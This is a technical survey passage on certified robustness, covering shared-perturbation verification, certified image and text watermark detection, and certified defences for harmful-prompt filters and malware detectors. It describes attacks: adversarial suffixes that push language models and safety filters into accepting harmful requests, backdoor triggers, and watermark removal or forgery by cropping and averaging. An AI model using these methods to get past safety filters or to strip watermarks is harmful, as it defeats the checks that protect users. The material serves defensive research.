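Suppose the same change δ, a single number between −0.3 and 0.3, is applied to two images, and a verifier has proved that the first image's margin is at least 0.2 + δ and the second's is at least 0.2 − δ. Either bound can drop to −0.1, so per-image certification fails on both. But the first image is at risk only if δ is −0.2 or lower, and the second only if δ is 0.2 or higher, so no single δ can make the network misclassify both.

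For real images, δ is a list of pixel changes, and the linear bounds from branch-and-bound verifiers take the form

marginᵢ(δ) ≥ aᵢ·δ + bᵢ

for image i and each wrong class. Per-image certification puts the worst δ for each image into its own bound. Zeng and colleagues keep the bounds as functions of δ and use a mixed-integer program to find one δ that leaves as few images certified as possible. Each image has one binary variable for whether it is still certified and one for each wrong class, to select the class with the lowest bound. For 100 images and ten classes this makes 1,000 binary variables, however large the network is. An exact encoding would need one for every undecided ReLU on every image.

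Zeng and colleagues compute the linear bounds for each image separately, before the program combines them. Banerjee and Singh (2024), in *Relational DNN Verification With Cross Executional Bound Refinement*, choose the bounds jointly. They take a weighted average of several images' bounds, with weights λᵢ that sum to 1. The lowest value of this average under any shared change is

Σ λᵢbᵢ − ε‖Σ λᵢaᵢ‖₁.

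If this value is positive, no shared change can make the network misclassify all of these images. In the two-image example, equal weights cancel δ and leave 0.2. Banerjee and Singh adjust the weights and the slopes of the ReLU bounds together to maximize this value, then use the improved bounds in a program like Zeng and colleagues'.

The table gives certified accuracy in per cent, averaged over several random batches. Rows with batches of 100 come from Zeng and colleagues, and the others from Banerjee and Singh.

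| Images and training | Budget ε (L∞) | Images per batch | Separate changes | Shared change, Zeng and colleagues' method | Shared change, Banerjee and Singh's method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary | 4/255 | 100 | 93.3 | 95.3 | – |
| MNIST, ordinary | 6/255 | 100 | 69.0 | 78.7 | – |
| MNIST, ordinary | 8/255 | 100 | 40.7 | 52.0 | – |
| MNIST, adversarial | 32/255 | 100 | 54.3 | 67.0 | – |
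| CIFAR-10, adversarial | 3/255 | 100 | 28.7 | 33.0 | – |
| MNIST, interval | 0.13 | 20 | 74.5 | 75.0 | 89.0 |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial | 3/255 | 10 | 21.0 | 26.0 | 29.0 |
| CIFAR-10, interval | 6/255 | 10 | 17.0 | 17.0 | 39.0 |

The first three rows describe the same four-layer network. For a target error of 25%, its guaranteed budget is at least 4/255 if the attacker can change each image separately, and at least 6/255 if the change is shared. The shared case has no radii to sort, so finding the budget more precisely requires bisecting on ε for the whole batch and solving the program again each time.

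The joint program can't rescue very loose linear bounds. For the largest MNIST network that Zeng and colleagues tested, both methods certified nothing at 8/255. Much of the remaining gap is probably slack. In their comparison of defences at 16/255, an adversarially trained network had a certified accuracy of only 30.67%, but the strongest of three universal attacks lowered its accuracy by just 0.06 points from 98.88%. An interval-trained network had a similar clean accuracy and a certified accuracy of 95.66%. (The paper labels these images CIFAR-10, though clean accuracies near 99% would be surprisingly high for robust networks on that dataset.)

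Branching can remove some of the slack. Suresh, Banerjee and Singh, in *Relational Verification Leaps Forward with RABBit* (2024), combine two ways of splitting ReLUs. Splitting all the images together keeps the shared change in every bound, but the cases for each image multiply, so with two images and time for 100 cases, each image gets only about ten. Splitting each image separately explores more cases per image but accounts for the shared change only at the end. *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (2026) still describes branching for such problems as "much underexplored".

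### Which attackers the joint figures cover

A separate-input bound is always valid against a shared change, because an attacker who can choose a new change for each input can also choose the same one every time. A bound for a shared change may not hold if the attacker can vary the change between inputs, so an operator who reports a joint figure needs a reason to believe that the attacker can't do this.

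The graph certificate holds only if all the predictions come from one edited graph and the budget covers all the edits to it. If the attacker can submit a new version of the graph for each query, they can use the full budget against every prediction.

The image certificate applies only if the attacker adds the same numbers to every image. Banerjee and Singh give the natural example of a faulty input device, which distorts all inputs in the same way. A sticker on a camera lens fits less exactly because it hides or tints part of the scene, so the change in brightness depends on what is behind it. Clipping pixel values to their allowed range can also make the same intended change differ from image to image. In a filter for uploaded images, users can edit each file separately, so only the separate-input bound applies.

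Backdoor attacks can fit this threat model. The attacker tampers with the training data so that a fixed pattern, the trigger, causes errors on any image that contains it. Zeng and colleagues trained a network with a faint trigger of L∞ size 5/255, and its certified accuracy dropped sharply before the budget reached that size. With a small but fully bright trigger, the certified accuracies of the tampered and clean networks looked the same, because the trigger was far outside any budget the method could certify.

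### From one batch to new inputs

The program covers only the images in the batch, but an operator needs to know the accuracy on future inputs. *Cross-Input Certified Training for Universal Perturbations* (2024) defines the worst case for a whole distribution as the largest share of predictions that a single perturbation within ε can change.

Zeng and colleagues prove a bound for accuracy. With confidence 1 − ξ, the accuracy on the distribution under any shared change is at least the certified accuracy on a random batch of n images minus t, where t solves

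(1 + 4t) ln(1 + 4t) − 4t = (4/n) ln(1/ξ).

At 90% confidence, t is 11.5 percentage points for 100 images and 3.5 points for 1,000.

The proof only needs to check one change on new inputs, the one that is worst for the distribution as a whole. That change is unknown, but it doesn't depend on the batch, so the batch is an ordinary random sample for estimating accuracy under it. The batch's certified accuracy under that change exceeds the distribution's by more than t with probability at most ξ. The program's answer is the minimum over all changes, so it can't be higher than the batch's certified accuracy under this one.

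For the four-layer MNIST network at 6/255, a batch of 1,000 images gives a guaranteed accuracy above 84.73% with 90% confidence. Before deducting t, the accuracy on the batch itself is about 88.2%, compared with 78.7% for batches of 100. Small batches give lower figures because the program can tailor the change to a few images. The deduction t is larger than necessary. The number of images certified under the fixed worst change follows a binomial distribution, so the Clopper–Pearson limit used in randomised smoothing is also valid here and would raise the guarantee to about 86.8%.

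The guarantee requires the batch to be a random sample from the same source as the future inputs. It also assumes the attacker picks the change without seeing the inputs it will be applied to. An attacker who sees the next 20 images first can tailor the change to them, and with a single image, a shared change is the same as a separate one. If attackers can see the inputs first, the operator should certify many random batches of 20 and treat each batch as one sample.

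## Image watermark detection: a certified false-negative rate

Many companies that generate images with AI hide a watermark in them, a faint pattern that a detector can recognise. An attacker who wants to pass these images off as photographs can alter each file separately, so the joint bounds of the last section don't apply. *Certifiably Robust Image Watermark* (Jiang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) gave the first certified bound for this case, the certified false-negative rate. It is an upper bound on the share of watermarked images that any attack within an L2 budget R can make undetectable.

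### A detector that counts matching bits

The watermark is a secret string of 30 bits. An encoder network embeds it in an image, and a decoder network reads 30 bits from any image, watermarked or not. The detector flags an image if the share of matching bits is at least 0.83, or at least 25 of the 30 bits. Both networks follow HiDDeN, an established watermarking method, and the images are 128 by 128 pixels.

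The threshold limits false positives. Whatever 30 bits the decoder reads from an unmarked image, a randomly chosen watermark matches at least 25 of them with a probability of 1.6 in 10,000. (Jiang and colleagues give a rate below 1 in 10,000, which would take 26 bits.)

The threat model covers both removing a watermark and forging one on a real photograph, for example to discredit the photograph. The attacker knows the watermark, both networks and the smoothing procedure, and may use any method to find a perturbation of L2 size less than R.

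### Three ways to smooth the decoder

Randomised smoothing runs the decoder on many noisy copies of the image, but it was designed for classifiers that return one class. Jiang and colleagues tried three ways of adapting it to a decoder that returns a string of bits.

One approach is to take a separate majority vote for each bit of the watermark. Each bit then has its own certified radius, and the bound is the number of correct bits whose radius is at least R.

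Another approach is to treat the positions of the ones in the string as a set of labels. On each noisy copy, the decoder picks the positions most likely to hold a one, and the smoothed decoder returns the positions picked most often. An existing theorem for classifiers that assign several labels to each input bounds how many of the true positions an attack can remove.

The method that worked best, which Jiang and colleagues call regression smoothing, counts the matching bits in each noisy copy and takes the median of these counts, without reconstructing the string. They attribute its better results to the way it accounts for correlations between bits.

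Suppose every noisy copy has exactly three of its 30 bits wrong, with the errors spread evenly so that each bit is right in 90% of copies. With noise of σ = 0.1, each bit has a certified radius of 0.128. At an attack budget of R = 0.13, separate votes therefore guarantee no bits, because each bit's guarantee allows for the whole budget being used against that bit. The median number of matching bits is still 27 under any attack, because every noisy copy matches exactly 27.

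The median does not always guarantee a larger radius than certifying each bit separately. Suppose the bits fail in five fixed groups of six, each group fails in 9% of copies, and no two groups fail in the same copy. Each bit is then right 91% of the time and has a radius of 0.134. But 45% of copies match only 24 of the 30 bits, so the median guarantees detection only up to 0.013. The median's advantage is therefore an empirical finding about HiDDeN decoders, although it held on all three image sets that Jiang and colleagues tested.

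### The percentile bound

For some number of bits y, let p be the share of noisy copies of the unaltered image that match at least y bits. By the half-space argument for Gaussian smoothing, an attack of size R can't lower this share below

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − R/σ).

The median stays at y or higher as long as this is at least one half, which requires p ≥ Φ(R/σ). So at most a share Φ(−R/σ) of the original noisy copies may match fewer than y bits. The largest y that meets this condition is the Φ(−R/σ) percentile of the counts without an attack, and the median under attack cannot fall below it.

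For example, with σ = 0.1, noisy copies of a marked image might match fewer than 25 bits in 1% of cases, fewer than 26 in 3%, fewer than 27 in 8%, fewer than 28 in 20%, fewer than 29 in 45% and fewer than 30 in 75%.

| Budget R | Percentile that matters | Matching bits guaranteed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 29 |
| 0.05 | 31% | 28 |
| 0.10 | 16% | 27 |
| 0.15 | 6.7% | 26 |
| 0.20 | 2.3% | 25 |
| 0.25 | 0.6% | fewer than 25 |

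The other form of certificate starts from the 25 matching bits that detection requires. Since 99% of the copies match at least 25, the image's guaranteed budget is σΦ⁻¹(0.99), or 0.23.

In practice, the percentile has to be estimated from a sample. Jiang and colleagues use 10,000 noisy copies and a confidence level of 99.9%. At R = 0.1, about 1,587 copies should fall below the true percentile, but by chance there may be fewer. The safe choice is therefore a slightly lower rank, about the 1,475th count in ascending order. With 99.9% confidence, that count is no higher than the true percentile.

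For the image in the table, sampling error reduces the budget from 0.233 to about 0.221. Even if all 10,000 copies matched at least 25 bits, the budget could not exceed 0.32, so the certified false-negative rate is 100% at any larger R.

The published formula contains two mistakes. The paper sorts the accuracies from highest to lowest, but the formula requires the opposite order. The sum also omits the case where no copy falls below the percentile. As a result, for R above 0.52, the printed formula would return the highest accuracy as a lower bound when it should return no bound.

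### Certified rates and the threshold

The certified false-negative rate at R is the share of marked test images whose lower bound is under 25 bits. For an unmarked image, the same argument gives an upper bound on the median. This bound is the Φ(R/σ) percentile, which is the 84th when R = σ. The certified false-positive rate is the share of unmarked images whose upper bound reaches 25 bits.

An operator can instead start from a target rate and sort the images' budgets, as in earlier sections. The marked images are used to find the guaranteed budget against removal, and the unmarked ones to find the budget against forgery.

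Both budgets depend on the same threshold. The next table uses the marked image from before. Of its noisy copies, 0.1% match fewer than 22 bits and 0.6% match fewer than 24. For comparison, the table also includes an unmarked image whose bits behave like coin flips under noise. The budgets ignore sampling error.

| Threshold | Bits needed | Unmarked images flagged by chance | Budget against removal | Budget against forgery |
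|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.73 | 22 | 0.8% | 0.31 | 0.24 |
| 0.78 | 24 | 0.07% | 0.25 | 0.32 |
| 0.83 | 25 | 0.016% | 0.23 | 0.36 |
| 0.88 | 27 | 0.0004% | 0.14 | 0.45 |
| 0.93 | 28 | 0.00004% | 0.08 | 0.49 |

Jiang and colleagues varied the threshold in steps of 0.05 and found the same tradeoff in their measured curves. Lowering the threshold reduced the certified false-negative rate but raised the certified false-positive rate.

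An intermediate noise level σ works best. At R = 0.1, halving σ from 0.1 to 0.05 lowers the relevant percentile from 16% to 2.3%, so the bound depends on the few worst copies. Doubling σ to 0.2 raises the percentile to 31%, but the decoder misreads more bits in every copy.

Training with noise helps here too. Jiang and colleagues added a Gaussian noise layer between the encoder and the decoder during training, which greatly reduced the certified false-negative rate and slightly reduced the certified false-positive rate. For a fair comparison, they tuned the training so that the watermarks were about equally visible with and without the noise layer. On a standard similarity score where 1 means identical, marked images scored 0.943 without noise training and 0.941 with it.

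### Results against actual attacks

Jiang and colleagues also attacked the ordinary and the smoothed detector in four ways. As JPEG quality fell from 99 to 20, the ordinary detector's false-negative rate rose to 25%, while the smoothed detector's stayed near zero. A black-box attack that repeatedly queried the detector always removed the watermark eventually, but with the same number of queries it needed a larger perturbation against the smoothed detector.

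The other two attacks used the decoder's gradients, and one of them also simulated the smoothing by attacking the noisy copy that had the median count. Neither attack removed many watermarks with small perturbations. With larger perturbations, both succeeded less often against the smoothed detector.

In the forgery tests, the black-box attack failed against the smoothed detector at the usual threshold. To make a comparison possible, Jiang and colleagues lowered the threshold to 0.63, or 19 bits, which an unmarked image reaches by chance 10% of the time.

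These tests used only 100 noisy copies per image to save computation, so a median close to the threshold could land on the wrong side of it by chance.

### How little an L2 budget of 0.23 allows

A 128-by-128 colour image consists of 49,152 numbers. If they run from 0 to 1, a budget of 0.23 lets an attacker change about 3,500 of them by one brightness level each, out of the 256 levels in an ordinary image file. Rounding every number to the nearest level when the image is saved moves the image by about 0.25, which is more than the budget, so an operator should certify the saved image.

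Common ways of removing watermarks change an image by much more than the budget. Re-encoding that changes pixel values by a typical two steps has an L2 size of 1.7, over seven times the budget. Cropping and rotation move the content to different pixels, so nearly every pixel value can change a lot while the picture looks the same. Regeneration, in which another generative model redraws the image, also far exceeds the budget. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover the smoothed detector's good results against JPEG, which are only empirical.

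More noise and more samples would enlarge the budget, but only up to a limit set by how visible the watermark is. An attacker who recovers the original image has removed the watermark, so unless the detector also flags the original, the removal budget can't exceed the distance between the marked image and the original. Even added together, the removal budget of the marked image and the forgery budget of the original can't exceed that distance, because the detector's decision has to change somewhere on the line between the two images.

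Image-quality figures in *Training robust watermarking model may hurt authentication!* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) give an estimate of about 5 for this distance, for HiDDeN on photographs of the same size. The certified budget is less than a tenth of that, so better proofs could raise it, but a certificate against an L2 attack of size 10 would require a more visible watermark.

A forger can also exceed the budget by copying a watermark. Zhang and colleagues took 30 marked images from one user, subtracted the originals, averaged the differences and added the result to a new image. With StegaStamp, another watermarking method, the decoder then read 66.5% of the user's bits correctly after ordinary training, but 91% to 97% after training with Gaussian noise. Noise training strengthens the pattern that the forger copies, so the watermark of a model with a better certificate against small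 changes can be easier to forge. When the forger had to estimate the originals, the noise-trained models read only 66% to 72% of the bits correctly. Zhang and colleagues also propose an extra training loss that reduces how much of the watermark leaks this way.

### Certifying rotation and cropping

The same paper extends smoothing to geometric changes. Six numbers describe an affine transformation, which can scale, rotate, shear and shift an image. Zhang and colleagues add Gaussian noise to these numbers instead of the pixels and take a majority vote on whether the watermark verifies. The usual formula σΦ⁻¹(p) then gives a radius in the space of the six numbers.

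At the largest noise level, σ = 0.03, with 100,000 samples per image, the certified radius can be at most 0.114. If the origin of the coordinates is the image's centre, that corresponds to a rotation of about 4.6 degrees. Cropping 3% from each side and enlarging the rest to the original size requires a radius of 0.085. Measured as a change in pixel values, either edit would far exceed the L2 budget.

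Zhang and colleagues report average certified accuracies of 98.8% for affine changes and 99.6% for pixel changes. They count every verified image that has a certificate, however small its radius. They don't state the verification threshold or a certified false-positive rate. For one HiDDeN model, all test images passed verification and their average bit accuracy was 74.6%, so the threshold for that model can't have been higher than 74.6%.

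The geometric theorem also does not strictly cover an uploaded file. It adds the detector's noise to the attacker's six affine parameters and transforms the original image once, using the sum. A real detector receives an image that the attacker has already transformed, and it has to transform the pixels again. Applying two affine transformations in a row is not the same as adding their parameters, and each transformation interpolates between pixels.

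The pixel and geometric certificates are also separate, so neither covers an attacker who rotates an image slightly and then adds a perturbation. A noise-trained model verified all 100 images in a test of such combinations, but the test does not prove that the model is robust to them.

### Watermarks in the starting noise

Some newer methods hide the watermark in the noise that a diffusion model starts from. The detector runs the generation process backwards and compares the recovered noise with the secret pattern.

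Francati, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *The Coding Limits of Robust Watermarking for Generative Models*, tested one such method, which hides a codeword in the signs of 16,384 numbers. Blur, Gaussian noise and colour changes flipped at most 26% of the signs, and heavy JPEG compression flipped 32%. Error correction could recover the codeword in all of these cases. They then cropped 15 pixels from each side of a 512-by-512 image and enlarged the rest to the original size. In more than 1,000 tests, this flipped close to half of the signs and removed the watermark every time, although the images looked almost unchanged.

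Half is also the theoretical limit. An attacker who replaces every bit with a coin flip changes about half of them and leaves a uniformly random string unrelated to the original. A detector that flagged such strings would flag random unmarked strings just as often. Francati and colleagues prove that no binary watermark can combine a low false-positive rate with reliable detection once attackers can alter more than half the bits. They also construct a code that works when attackers can alter any fraction below half.

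The 30-bit detector fails to detect the watermark much earlier, at six wrong bits, because short strings match by chance more often. With 16,384 bits, a threshold of about 51.5% would be enough for a false-positive rate of 1 in 10,000.

The coding limit concerns bits, so it doesn't determine how much an attacker has to change the image. In *On the Intrinsic Limited Robustness of Latent-Based Watermarking*, Yeh, Yu and colleagues (2026) bound how far a change in the pixels can move the recovered noise. They find that both generating an image and running the process backwards can amplify differences. In their tests, even a five-degree rotation visibly shifted the recovered Tree-Ring pattern, although its ring shape should tolerate rotation. They set the detection threshold for a false-positive rate of 1%, and a stricter threshold would have missed more altered images.

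Yeh and colleagues conclude that the whole approach is inherently fragile and recommend marking finished images instead. The experiments support caution, but the theory does not prove fragility, because the bound multiplies the largest possible amplification of every step. Such products can greatly exceed the true amplification, as with the Lipschitz networks earlier. The crop-and-enlarge attack is stronger evidence of fragility, but Francati and colleagues tested it on only one method.

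No watermarking method can withstand an attacker with an unlimited budget. Francati and colleagues cite a 2023 proof by Hanlin Zhang and colleagues, which assumes the attacker can make small random edits and check whether the quality is still acceptable. An attacker who repeats these two steps eventually erases any watermark.

### A text watermark that certifies the message

*CertMark* (Batorski, Spurek and Swoboda, September 2026) presents a text watermark with a different guarantee, which needs no edit budget. The watermark hides a message, such as a user's identity, in the random choices a language model makes as it picks each token. A secret key and the message together determine those choices, and the text has the same distribution as ordinary output.

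To read the message, the decoder scores how well each candidate fits the text. The scores of wrong candidates follow a known distribution, so the decoder can calculate the probability that any of them would reach the winning score by chance. It returns the message only if this probability is below a chosen level, such as 1%, and otherwise abstains. The method splits long messages into chunks, each with its own certificate.

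At the 1% level, a decoder given only the text incorrectly decoded 0.6% of the watermarked chunks from Qwen3.5-4B. It abstained on 8% of chunks in text completions and 73% in summaries, where the model has less freedom in choosing words. With Llama-3.1-8B, it abstained on 99% of chunks in summaries.

The certificate for text limits wrong answers but not abstentions, and an abstention counts as a miss for anyone trying to detect AI-generated text. An attacker who rewrites the whole text can make the decoder abstain every time without violating the guarantee. The certificate for images does limit misses, provided the attack stays within a budget.

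The text certificate also covers only matches that arise by chance. Someone who pastes in long passages generated for another user can make the decoder find that user's message. Reusing one key for many texts may cause problems even without an attacker, because identical passages produce the same random numbers. At the 0.1% level, the text-only decoder certified a message in 6 of 950 unwatermarked chunks from Qwen3.5-4B, when about one was expected.

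## Harmful prompts and malware: budgets counted in tokens and bytes

Budgets for text and program files count edits, because a token (a word or piece of a word, the unit language models read) or a byte is either changed or unchanged. The attacker also has more freedom than with images, because the altered input doesn't have to look natural. For example, an attacker can add gibberish after a harmful request or megabytes of padding after a virus.

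### Erasing what the attacker may have added

Chatbot operators often run a safety filter, a classifier that flags harmful requests before the model answers them. In 2023, Andy Zou and colleagues automated the search for strings of tokens that, when added after a harmful request, make a language model comply with it. Strings of 20 tokens worked up to 84% of the time against GPT-3.5. In *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*, Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023) used the same search against a filter built on DistilBERT, a small language model, and found that 12 added tokens were enough to get every harmful test prompt past it.

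The erase-and-check defence runs the filter on the prompt as submitted, then without its last token, without its last two, and so on, up to d erased tokens. It flags the prompt if the filter flags any of these versions.

Suppose an attacker appends *a* tokens to a harmful prompt *P* that the filter flags, where *a* is at most *d*. The versions that the procedure checks include the attacked prompt without its last *a* tokens, which is *P*. The filter flags *P*, so the procedure is guaranteed to flag the attacked prompt.

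This argument holds whichever tokens the attacker chose, however the attacker found them and however the filter works. It also covers other placements. If the attacker may insert one block of tokens anywhere, the procedure tries erasing every block of up to d consecutive tokens. If the attacker may scatter tokens through the prompt, it tries erasing every possible set of up to d tokens. In both cases, one of the erasures removes exactly what the attacker added. If the filter's answers are partly random and it flags P with probability p, the procedure flags the attacked prompt with probability at least p.

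The budget in the proof is a number of tokens, but users submit text. If the added characters change how the end of the request P is split into tokens, erasing whole tokens may not recover P exactly.

### A bound that stays flat up to d

The certified detection rate is the share of unaltered harmful prompts that the filter flags. Kumar and colleagues used the language model Llama 2 as the filter, and it flagged 92% of 520 harmful requests from AdvBench, a standard collection. With d = 20, the FNR is therefore at most 8% for every suffix of up to 20 tokens. For longer suffixes, the only guaranteed bound is 100%.

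Of the prompts, 92% have a certified radius of d, here 20 tokens, and the other 8% have a radius of 0. The guaranteed budget is therefore 20 tokens for any target error rate from 8% up to just under 100%, and there is none for a target below 8%. The error bound stays at 8% up to d tokens and then jumps to 100%, whereas for the image classifiers in earlier sections it rises gradually with the budget. The operator chooses d, and raising it to 30 moves the jump to 30 tokens without changing the 8%.

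An attacker who knows d can append d + 1 tokens so that no erasure recovers the clean request. The attacker still has to get every checked version past the filter at once, which may be difficult.

After training on 400 harmful and 400 safe prompts, DistilBERT flagged all 120 harmful test prompts. Its true miss rate could still be as high as 2.5%, at 95% confidence. The training and test prompts came from the same collection.

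Kumar and colleagues also considered taking a majority vote over the erased versions, as in randomised smoothing. An adversarial suffix of length a leaves some of its text in a of these versions, and in the worst case the filter passes all of them. With d = 20, a majority vote can't certify more than 10 tokens. Erase-and-check can certify more because it protects only the detection of harmful prompts, rejecting a prompt if the filter flags any version. It doesn't guarantee that a safe prompt will pass. Kumar and colleagues accept this on the grounds that few people would try to make a harmless request look harmful.

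### The price of a larger d

A larger d requires more filter runs and causes more false alarms. For a prompt of n tokens, the procedure needs d + 1 runs against suffixes and roughly n·d runs against a single inserted block. Against scattered tokens, it needs one run for every set of at most d tokens. The table lists the exact counts for a prompt of 36 tokens, such as a 16-token request with 20 tokens added.

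| d | Tokens at the end | One block anywhere | Scattered tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | 106 | 7,807 |
| 6 | 7 | 202 | 2.4 million |
| 20 | 21 | 531 | 55 billion |

The procedure can stop at the first flag, but a safe prompt must go through every run. With DistilBERT on a fast graphics processor, protecting against scattered tokens took 0.32 seconds per safe prompt for d = 2, 4.59 seconds for d = 4 and 28 seconds for d = 6.

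Each additional run is another chance of a false alarm. If every run had an independent 0.1% chance of one, 21 runs would flag 2% of safe prompts and 531 runs would flag 41%. In practice, errors from different runs fall on the same prompts much more often than independence implies. With d = 20 against suffixes, the Llama 2 version labelled 97% of safe prompts correctly, an FPR of 3%. The DistilBERT version still labelled 98.3% correctly when it erased blocks of up to 30 tokens. DistilBERT was trained partly on shortened safe prompts labelled as safe, and Llama 2 was instructed to pass requests that are too short or incomplete to judge.

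The false-alarm rates were measured on short prompts, averaging about 15 tokens, so a large d adds few new versions to check. In the block setting, DistilBERT's time per prompt rose only from 0.28 seconds at d = 10 to 0.30 seconds at d = 30. A page of text would produce far more versions, and the false-alarm rate could be higher.

Erase-and-check can't avoid some false alarms. If the filter correctly flags "How do I build a bomb", erase-and-check must also flag "How do I build a bomb shelter", because the second prompt is the first with a token or two added, and the guarantee covers every addition, including those that make the request harmless.

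Kumar and colleagues also tested a faster version that checks a random 30% of the erased suffixes. It detected more than 90% of the 20-token attacks they generated, in under 0.03 seconds per prompt. Its provable detection rate is much lower because the sample has only a 30% chance of including the clean request.

### Deleting bytes from program files

Malware authors can overwrite and remove bytes as well as add them. In *RS-Del*, Huang, Marchant and colleagues (2023) certify a detector against all three kinds of edit. The budget is the edit distance, the smallest number of single-byte insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one file into the other.

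Their method is a form of randomised smoothing that deletes bytes instead of adding Gaussian noise. It deletes each byte of the file with probability p, for example 99.5%, and passes the remaining bytes to MalConv, a neural network that takes raw program files as input. It repeats this many times and flags the file if MalConv flags more than half of the shortened copies.

It may seem that noise made only of deletions couldn't protect against the other edits. But suppose the attacker overwrites r bytes. With probability p^r, random deletion removes all r of these positions. What remains then comes only from bytes that the two files share, so the original and the attacked file produce the same remainders with the same probabilities. Let μ be the probability that MalConv flags a remainder of the original. Cases in which at least one of the r positions survives have a total probability of 1 −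 p^r, so they can contribute at most that much to μ. The rest of μ comes from cases that are equally likely for the attacked file. MalConv therefore flags a remainder of the attacked file with a probability of at least

μ − 1 + p^r.

The same reasoning works for insertions and deletions. If the attacker inserts r bytes, random deletion removes all of them with probability p^r and leaves what it would have left of the original, so the flag probability is at least p^r·μ. If the attacker deletes r bytes, random deletion would have removed those same bytes from the original with probability p^r, so the flag probability is at least 1 − (1 − μ)/p^r. Neither bound is lower than the one for substitutions. Huang and colleagues prove that the substitution bound covers any mixture of r edits by comparing the two files through their longest common subsequence of bytes.

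The certified radius is the largest r at which the bound is still at least one half, which is

r = log(1.5 − μ) / log p, rounded down.

With p = 99.5%, the radius can't exceed 138 bytes, even if MalConv flags every remainder.

The paper also lists formulas for attackers who can make only some kinds of edit. The proof counts the edits that turn the attacked file back into the original, so the formula labelled "insertion" applies to an attacker who deletes bytes. With p = 99.5% and μ = 99.9%, applying it to an attacker who inserts bytes would give a radius of 1,239 when the correct one is 138.

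### Certified bytes and the false-positive rate

The main test set contains about 14,000 Windows programs, half of them malicious. Without smoothing, MalConv classified 98.9% correctly.

| Deletion probability p | Clean accuracy | Median certified radius (bytes) | Largest possible radius (bytes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 97.1% | 6 | 6 |
| 95% | 97.8% | 13 | 13 |
| 97% | 97.4% | 22 | 22 |
| 99% | 98.1% | 68 | 68 |
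| 99.5% | 96.5% | 137 | 138 |
| 99.9% | 83.7% | 688 | 692 |

At p = 99.5%, certified accuracy is 91% at 128 bytes and zero above 138. The median certified radius is 137 bytes, the largest that can be certified from 4,000 sampled remainders at the 95% confidence level used, so this curve is also close to a single step. Surprisingly, a detector can work with one byte in 200. Huang and colleagues suggest that the many remainders together cover most of the file, and that the signs of malware in these files may be repeated or otherwise easy to detect. On a second collection of files, accuracy dropped more, from 98.9% to 92.1% for a median radius of 22 bytes and to 86.9% for 68 bytes.

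Antivirus users don't tolerate many false alarms, so Huang and colleagues adjusted MalConv's threshold in each setting until the smoothed detector flagged 0.5% of harmless files. For the certified results they did this on the test files themselves, which makes those results slightly optimistic. Because the false positive rate is fixed, weaker detectors mainly miss more malware. At p = 99.5%, the false negative rate without an attack is 6.8%.

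The figure of 91% at 128 bytes covers harmless and malicious files together, so it doesn't give the certified FNR directly. Even if nearly all the uncertified files were malicious, the FNR would be at most about 18%. The guaranteed budget is therefore at least 128 bytes for a target of 20%, but there is no guaranteed budget for a target of 5%.

A malware detector, like a prompt filter, mainly needs protection against harmful inputs altered to pass as harmless. Huang and colleagues therefore also lowered the share of remainders that MalConv has to flag before the detector flags the file. To keep the FPR at 0.5%, they made MalConv flag individual remainders less readily.

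| Share of flagged remainders needed | FNR without attack | Median radius, malicious files | Median radius, harmless files |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 6.8% | 137 | 137 |
| 10% | 6.8% | 455 | 20 |
| 5% | 6.6% | 578 | 10 |
| 1% | 7.1% | 582 | 1 |
| 0.5% | 6.9% | 506 | 0 |

Lowering the required share of flagged versions to 5% quadruples the median radius for malware, with almost no change in ordinary errors. Harmless files lose nearly all their protection, but attackers have little reason to target them. Erase-and-check lowers the requirement as far as possible, to a single flagged version. For malware, the benefit of lowering the share stops at around 1%, probably because the stricter MalConv flags fewer of the partly deleted versions of each malicious file.

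Budgets of this size cover only the smallest of the published attacks. Two attacks that edit the file header change a median of 17 and 58 bytes, while three others change about 17,000, 35,000 and 2.1 million. Huang and colleagues ran all five against a detector with p = 97%, which can certify at most 22 bytes. Neither header attack succeeded, although the larger one exceeds that budget. Smoothing had mixed effects on the three larger attacks. On the main test set, it lowered the success rate from 74% with ordinary MalConv to 57% for an attack that moves code around, but raised it from 58% to 85% for an attack that fills unused space with noise. An attack that appends sections from harmless programs succeeded less often on one collection (54% instead of 99%) but always succeeded on the other (100% instead of 76%).

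A guarantee of 128 bytes still has some practical value. Huang and colleagues ran a widely used set of hand-written detection rules on a sample of files and found that 83% of the matches depended on fewer than 128 bytes, so edits within that limit would defeat most of them.

### What language models can certify

Deleting 99.5% of a 16-token request would usually leave nothing to classify, so text filters must use much less noise, which shrinks their budgets to a few tokens. To address this, *AdaptDel* (Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2025) varies the deletion rate with the input, and reports that the median number of texts covered by a certificate grew by up to 30 orders of magnitude. With a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens and a text of 100 tokens, each additional substitution multiplies the number of texts by about a million, so 30 orders of magnitude could mean only about five more substitutions.

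In *Towards the Worst-Case Robustness of Large Language Models*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2025) bounded robustness from above and below. They improved an existing white-box attack by ensuring that text splits into the same tokens during the attack as in actual use. With 20 added tokens, the attack reduced the robustness of most defences without random noise to nearly zero. Defences with random noise resisted the attack in more than 60% of cases, but the researchers don't trust that figure, because noise can stop an attack from finding weaknesses that exist.

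The lower bound comes from the argument behind Gaussian smoothing, which considers the worst detector that flags the same share p of the noisy copies of the original prompt. With text, finding that detector is a knapsack problem in which the possible noisy copies are items to pack until their total probability reaches p. If the noise masks each token with probability β and the attacker replaces d tokens, the lower bound is p − 1 + β^d, the same formula as for random deletion.

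The average certified budget on AdvBench was 2.02 substitutions with GPT-4o as the detector and randomly replaced tokens as the noise. Against suffixes, it was 6.41 tokens with Llama-3-8B (the abstract attributes this figure to GPT-4o), well short of the 20 tokens that attackers commonly add. These averages don't give the false negative rate at a given budget.

Better proofs could hardly increase the first figure, because changing one word turns "how to make a bomb" into "how to make a cake". A detector that classifies both requests correctly can't have a radius of even one substitution on either. Chen and colleagues estimate that replacing the model with human judgement would raise the average only to 2.12.

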